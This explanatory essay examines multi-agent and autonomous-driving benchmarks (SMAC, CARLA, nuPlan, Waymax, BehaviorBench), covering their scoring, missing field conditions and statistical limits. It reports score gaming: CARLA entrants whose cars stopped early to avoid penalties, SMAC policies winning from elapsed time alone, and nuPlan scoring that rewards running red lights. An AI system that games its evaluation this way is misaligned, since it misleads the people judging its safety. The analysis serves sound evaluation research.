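A drone-show operator can check a scripted flight before take-off, but nobody can list in advance everything a learned policy will do. Researchers therefore rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules for comparing methods. The standard benchmarks run in simulation, and most leave out the conditions that caused trouble in the field, such as late messages, neighbouring vehicles or robots that get stuck, and queues for human help.

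### Battles and small simulated robots

The best-known suite for cooperative MARL is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which uses the video game StarCraft II. Each unit in a small army is an agent that sees only within its sight range and chooses where to move and whom to attack. The game's built-in program controls the enemy units, and the score is the share of battles the learned army wins. Good methods now win nearly every battle on most of SMAC's maps.

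Some of those wins required little reaction to the enemy. Researchers found that on many maps a policy could win some of its battles when its only input was how long the battle had lasted. The maps varied so little that a memorised sequence of moves was enough. They therefore released SMACv2, which randomises starting positions and unit types. Standard algorithms lost many more battles on it, but the units in each army still train together and face the same program.

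VMAS is closer to robotics. It simulates simple robots on a flat surface in tasks such as carrying a package together, and runs thousands of simulations in parallel. In the "give way" task, which resembles the corridor jam, two robots face each other in a narrow passage and one has to back into a recess to let the other through. BenchMARL, a companion program, runs many algorithms on VMAS, SMACv2 and other suites with the same settings, so that differences in results come from the algorithms and not from one team's careful tuning. It compares average returns, so a 10% rise may mean fewer collisions or just faster trips.

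Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, the suite of jointed robots on which Gu and colleagues tested their constrained algorithms, is a common choice for safe MARL. The suite records a cost when the robot gets too close to the walls and other obstacles around it. It reports this cost separately from the return, an advantage over the other suites. But the agents are all parts of one body, so they never interact with agents that were trained separately.

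### CARLA's routes and penalties

CARLA simulates towns, weather and camera images. On its leaderboard, a car drives a set route among scripted traffic and staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. The score for a route is the percentage completed multiplied by an infraction penalty, as CARLA RAI Challenge's *RAI Leaderboard* defines it. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* sets a factor for each infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles and runs one red light scores

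100 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 25

Version 2.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard kept the penalty factors for collisions and red lights, according to *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, but its routes are 7 to 10 kilometres long and contain many hazards. Penalties accumulated over these routes, and some entrants found that they could score more by stopping early. A car that hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route scores 20 × 0.60² = 7.2 if it stops after a fifth of the route, but 100 × 0.60¹⁰ ≈ 0.6 if it finishes.

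The CARLA Leaderboard considered this against the spirit of the contest and changed the formula. In version 2.1, set out in CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ c × n), summed over the kinds of infraction

where n is the number of infractions of one kind and c is their weight: 1.0 for pedestrians, 0.70 for vehicles, 0.60 for fixed objects and 0.40 for red lights. The same car now scores 8.3 if it stops after a fifth of the route and 12.5 if it finishes. Stopping can still pay when the trouble comes late. A car that drives the first half perfectly and would hit three vehicles in the second half scores 50 by stopping and 32 by finishing.

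Under either formula, a car that hits a pedestrian but completes the route scores 50, the same as one that drives perfectly but stops halfway. The two could not count as equal in a safety case, though equal scores may be reasonable for ranking research projects.

### Recorded scenes in nuPlan and Waymax

Two other driving suites start from recordings of real traffic. In nuPlan, the tested policy controls one car for about 15 seconds, and the score combines safety, progress and comfort. The best results on its standard set, Val14, are close. Gigaflow's policy scored 93.8 with reactive traffic, while *CaRL* (2025) reports 93.1 for a policy trained on a thousandth as much data.

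The other is Waymo's simulator, Waymax (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023). It uses nine-second recordings with up to 128 road users. The first second provides the starting conditions, and the simulator runs the rest. Waymax reports separately how often the car collides, leaves the road or moves in a way no real car could.

Both suites usually control the surrounding cars with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for a driver's acceleration:

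dv/dt = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)² ]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front, s\* the target gap and a the car's maximum acceleration. The exponent δ is usually 4. A car at half its target speed on an open road accelerates at 94% of a. If another car then cuts in and leaves half the target gap, the acceleration becomes about −3a, which is firm braking. IDM cars therefore make room for almost any car that cuts in. In nuPlan they follow the centre of the lane, and in Waymax they follow the path the recorded driver took.

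The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge uses the same recordings for a different purpose. Entrants simulate everyone in the scene several times and are scored on how closely the results match the distribution of real behaviour. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two leading entries in 2024 scored well on realism but had collisions in 5% to 6% of scenes and cars leaving the road in 6% to 12%. If an engineer tests a new policy in such traffic, the simulated drivers will cause many of the crashes.

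### The suites against the field

This table covers the standard tasks in each suite. Researchers can modify most of the suites, but scores from a modified version can't be compared with published ones.

| Field condition | SMACv2 | VMAS | Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing error | Limited sight, otherwise exact | Exact in most tasks | Exact | Simulated sensors, or exact positions | Errors in recorded labels | Errors in recorded labels |
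| Message loss | No messages | Messages in some tasks, none lost | No messages | No messages | No messages | No messages |
| Unfamiliar partners | Team trains together | Team trains together | Parts of one body | Scripted traffic | IDM cars | IDM or replayed cars |
| Reactive people | None | None | None | Cars react, staged pedestrians do not | Cars react, pedestrians do not | Cars adjust speed only |
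| Agents under learned control | 5 to 20 | Usually under 10 | A few body parts | 1 | 1 | 1 in the usual test, up to 128 |
| Duration | A minute or two | Under a minute | Under a minute | Several minutes or more | About 15 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Faults shared by many units | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| Human help that can run out | None | None | None | None | None | None |

Whether CARLA tests sensing depends on how it is used. The suite can render camera images and laser scans, but the Gigaflow and Tartu teams both gave their policies the exact positions of other road users, so their CARLA scores don't measure perception. nuPlan and Waymax contain real perception errors, made by the software that labelled their recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention wrong traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment.

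The listed durations are too short for most of the failures described so far to appear. The e-pucks took almost 15 minutes on average to leave behind a robot with dead motors, and Waymo's backlog in San Francisco built up over most of an hour. An eight-second test can't show whether a stopped car will move again. CARLA version 2.0 penalises a car for failing to give way to an emergency vehicle. This is the nearest any of these suites comes to the San Francisco problem, but it tests only one car, so it can't reproduce an ambulance meeting a street full of stationary robotaxis.

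### What ten thousand clean scenes would prove

Papers on self-play driving often test on 10,000 scenes that the policy has not seen. At nine seconds each, these add up to 25 hours. If a policy had no collision in any of them, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its collision rate at

3 / 25 hours = one per 8.3 hours

Human drivers crash far less often. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues cite an estimate of one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. At an average of 30 kilometres per hour, that is one per 827 hours, about 100 times rarer than the bound. To match it, a policy would have to complete 992,000 scenes without a collision. The national figure they cite, one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres, is 32 times rarer still, partly because many minor crashes are not reported to the police.

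There are not enough recordings for such a test. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains a little over 250 hours of driving, according to Fu and colleagues. Even with no collisions in 250 hours, the upper bound on the collision rate would be one per 83 hours, ten times the San Francisco rate.

In replayed traffic, the self-play policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained with three hours of human driving had at-fault collisions in 0.6% of scenes. That is 60 collisions in 25 hours, or one every 25 minutes. The replayed cars could not react to the policy's driving, so the true rate in traffic might be much lower. The test can show that this policy is better than one with a rate of 2.1%, but it cannot distinguish between policies that perform close to human level.

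### Choosing the hard scenes

Because most driving is uneventful, an hour of difficult scenes is more useful than an hour of ordinary driving, up to a limit.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, built such a set as part of a suite called BehaviorBench. They gave every scene in the Waymo validation set an interactivity score, which rises with:

- the number of road users whose recorded paths crossed the human driver's path;
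- how much the driver steered, braked and accelerated;
- the time spent less than three seconds from a possible collision;
- the number of road users within 40 metres;
- the distance to the destination.

The score is halved if the driver neither turned nor changed lanes. The 1,000 highest-scoring scenes make up the hard set, and another 1,000 drawn at random are used for comparison.

Taken alone, 1,000 scenes are two and a half hours of driving, and passing all of them would bound the collision rate at one per 50 minutes. But these scenes came from a pool of about 44,000, or 110 hours. If a policy passed all 1,000 and was certain to pass the easier ones too, the result would be equivalent to 110 collision-free hours, with a bound of one collision per 37 hours. Selection makes each simulated hour up to 44 times as informative, but the size of the pool still limits the total evidence. Matching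 the San Francisco rate would take a pool of at least 2,480 hours of driving, which an operator with a large fleet has but academic researchers generally do not.

The bound is too pessimistic in one respect, because Waymo picked many of the dataset's recordings for their interactions, and an hour of them is harder than an hour of ordinary driving by a factor that nobody has published. But the estimate may also be too optimistic, since the score ranks scenes by how difficult they were for the human driver, and a learned policy can fail in other scenes. The Tartu policy's swing into the oncoming lane can happen with only a red light and an empty road. Such a scene would get a low interactivity score, so the assumption that a policy is "certain to pass the easier ones" is the weak step in the argument.

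The hard scenes change which method scores best on BehaviorBench. A car scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its destination. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and for staying aligned and centred in its lane.

| Planner | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, self-play traffic | Hard scenes, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
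| IDM | 55.4 | 15.1 | 20.6 | 12.2 |
| PDM, rule-based | 63.9 | 24.1 | 29.2 | 20.7 |
| PPO, trained by self-play | 58.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 37.1 |
| PDM and PPO combined | 69.1 | 57.1 | 74.0 | 52.4 |

PDM compares 15 ways of following its lane at different speeds and picks the best. It never changes lanes. It beats the self-play policy on random scenes but scores about half as much on hard ones. The planner that combines the two switches to the self-play policy whenever all 15 of PDM's options score poorly. Distelzweig and colleagues also found that lane-following with a collision check outscores learned planners such as PlanTF and DTPP on nuPlan's Val14 set. A score in the nineties on that set is therefore weak evidence that a policy can negotiate with other drivers.

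### Phantom collisions and red lights

Labeling errors also make low collision rates hard to measure accurately. When Fu and colleagues replayed the recorded human drives in Waymax, 0.61% to 0.67% of them registered a collision, even though the people had not crashed. Waymax counts a collision whenever the rectangles around two road users overlap, and the recorded rectangles are sometimes slightly too large or in the wrong place.

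Fu and colleagues call the human collision rate a lower bound for performance, but Gigaflow's policy went below it, with collisions in 0.42% of scenes. This is possible because a policy can steer away from a badly placed rectangle that a replayed human would drive straight through. Of Gigaflow's 187 collisions, 41.7% existed when the scene began, usually with a pedestrian, and 55.6% were caused by IDM cars, for example by swerving into the tested car. The remaining five were avoidable, but eliminating them would lower the rate only from 0.424% to 0.413%, a difference too small to stand out in a results table.

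Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy on 1,118 nuPlan scenes and examined all 15 collisions. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other cars that ran red lights. This inspection is more informative than the score, but the team that built the policy also decided who was to blame, so an independent rule would help. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) calls a scenario "potentially safe" if every vehicle in it has some safe way to drive. A crash in such a scenario is reason to suspect the tested system, while a crash in any other may be nobody's fault. The rule is hard to apply because it requires working out whether a safe way to drive existed.

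CARLA's definition of a red-light violation is stricter than some traffic law. CARLA requires a car to have fully entered the junction before the light turns red, whereas in Miami Springs, Florida, a car commits a violation only if it crosses the stop line after the light has turned red, according to the City of Miami Springs' *Violation Definition*. Most of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed broke CARLA's rule but would not break a law like this one. Two red-light violations on one route are enough to halve the driving score.

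Their stop-sign violations were more mixed. In 62% of 117 cases, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, it did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous. CARLA multiplies the score by 0.80 for each violation, so the score alone does not distinguish a car that rolls through an empty junction from one that pulls out in front of somebody, even though the second matters much more for safety.

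nuPlan's scoring does not penalise running a red light. It rewards progress and penalises hard braking, so a car can score higher by driving through. Gigaflow's policy had learned in training to stop at red lights, and it still led on both suites. A policy tuned only to nuPlan would not have that incentive to stop.

### How rarely swarms fly outdoors

Swarm robotics has no equivalent of Waymax, and researchers mostly build their own tests. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers that proposed new methods for controlling swarms, verifying them or dividing up their tasks. Only 8% of the papers (about 26) included an outdoor experiment, and only 1% (about three) included one with more than three drones.

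The papers came from five years of four engineering conferences (IROS, ICRA, ICCPS and CDC) and were tagged "multi-robot" or "swarm". This selection is easy to repeat, but it excludes company and military work, as well as journals, where a team might be more likely to publish a long field campaign. The 1% figure covers only drones, so it would exclude a paper with 20 ground robots in a field.

Sampling error matters less. If the 330 papers were a random sample of a larger literature, three papers would be consistent with a true share between about 0.2% and 2.6%. Even at 2.6%, hardly any published swarm methods would have flown outdoors with more than three drones. The survey comes from researchers who were already arguing for outdoor testing, but the counts are so lopsided that a stricter or looser reading of "outdoor" would hardly change the conclusion.

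Outdoor flights can also be weak evidence. Choi and colleagues' LiDAR swarm would pass the survey's test with only three outdoor flights.

### In defence of simple benchmarks

Simple suites are useful because they are cheap to run, anyone can repeat them, and they can isolate one question at a time. Field trials lack these advantages. The week-long trial of 100 cars on Interstate 24 lost a day to rain and could not separate the effect of the controllers from that of the day's traffic.

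Speed is the strongest part of this defence. Waymax can run the whole validation set in under two minutes on one machine with eight processors. PufferDrive, the open-source simulator that the Tartu team used, runs about 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan. This speed made it practical for Cornelisse and colleagues to train separate policies with different amounts of human driving and compare them, which nobody could have done on public roads.

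*CaRL* notes that a fast simulator that approximates a slower one may be easier to solve, so a policy trained in the fast simulator should be tested in the slower one. The Tartu policy's difficulties when it was moved to CARLA support this.

Benchmark results are only partly repeatable. Sisask and colleagues ran each CARLA route three times because the results changed with the random seed. On the version 1.0 routes, the share completed by their Deep Sets model varied by about five percentage points. Training also adds variation. In BehaviorBench, three training runs of the combined planner that differed only in the seed gave results with a standard deviation of 5.6 points in replayed traffic. A two-point improvement reported from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

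A benchmark suite can isolate an ability only if its tasks require that ability. SMAC was supposed to test coordination under limited sight, but policies that received no observations could win some of its battles. Researchers used Val14 to test planning in traffic, but lane-following nearly solves it. In both cases, people discovered the problem by trying a deliberately crude method. Developers of any new suite could start with the same check, which takes little effort.

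The defence therefore holds when the score is used to compare two training methods, but not when someone quotes it as evidence of safety. It also doesn't explain the empty rows in the table. Most of the missing conditions would be easy to simulate, with the exception of realistic pedestrians. Dropping 40% of messages at random takes one line of code, a stuck robot that still signals to its neighbours is easy to add to VMAS, and a limited pool of human helpers can be modelled as a queue.

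### Newer tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to improve the simulated traffic. It starts from a result in the Waymax paper, which trained policies with either cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) or replayed human drivers, then tested each policy with both.

| Trained with | Collisions with IDM cars | Collisions with replayed drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed drivers | 4.9% | 8.7% |
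| IDM cars | 6.5% | 25.2% |

Replayed drivers are harder for both policies because they never brake for the tested car. But the policy trained with IDM cars got almost four times worse, while the other got less than twice as bad. The IDM-trained policy had apparently learned to rely on other drivers to avoid a crash.

BehaviorBench therefore varies the traffic. Besides IDM cars and replayed drivers, it includes cars that imitate human driving and cars trained by self-play with aggressive, normal or cautious settings. Cautious traffic was the hardest for most planners. On the hard scenes, the combined planner scored 53.2 among aggressive drivers and 39.1 among cautious ones. Slow cars may have kept it from reaching its destination before the scene ended, and failing to arrive in time counts as a complete failure.

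Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training partners. The scores in the earlier table are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The self-play planner lost 38% of its score when replayed drivers replaced self-play traffic, but PDM lost 29% and the plain IDM planner lost 41%, neither of which had training partners. Self-play traffic seems to be easier for rule-based planners too, so much of the drop may not be due to overfitting. The Waymax experiment is stronger evidence because it compares policies that differ only in their training partners.

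Benchmarks still simulate pedestrians and cyclists poorly. In BehaviorBench they replay recorded movements, so they will walk or ride into a car that arrives a second earlier than the human driver did. *SHRED* (October 2026) trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, giving each type its own way of moving, rewards and destinations. In Gigaflow, by contrast, a simulated pedestrian moves by the same equations as a car. Pedestrians that learn can hesitate or step back, which the fixed ones in the Tartu tests could not. However, they may also learn conventions that suit the cars they trained with but that real pedestrians don't share.

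Other researchers have changed which scenes a policy practises. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, rank training scenes by usefulness. One of their measures is

usefulness = p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of cars that reach their destination. It peaks at 0.25 when half of them succeed and falls to 0.01 when 99% do. With such rankings, policies reached a 99% success rate a billion steps sooner than with random scenes, which cut the training time by 77%. The measure is also zero for a scene in which every car fails. That makes sense for training, since a hopeless scene teaches little, but a safety test should keep exactly those scenes. Koprulu and colleagues also found that earning a high reward and driving like a person are separate achievements, so a benchmark that measures one can't stand in for the other.

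Guan and colleagues describe a similar shift for policies that drive from camera images. Older tests measured how far a planned path was from the path a person took. Newer ones let the policy drive in simulation, focus on rare situations, or, as in Waymo's WOD-E2E, consider which paths human raters preferred. NAVSIM falls between the older and newer tests. It scores a few seconds of a planned path against recorded traffic that does not react, which is quick but can't show how a mistake would develop.

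All of this work improves the rows for partners and people, and some of it improves the row for sensing. None of it adds to the rows for shared faults and human help, and the tests are still short. Filling those two rows would require a different kind of test. A simulator could run several hundred copies of one policy on a map the size of Tartu's for an hour, then switch off the traffic lights in a third of the city while a fixed number of simulated assistants answered requests. The score could be the largest number of cars stopped at once and the time an ambulance needed to cross the city. The vehicles could be simple rectangles, as they are in Gigaflow, because the test depends on how many there are and how long they wait.
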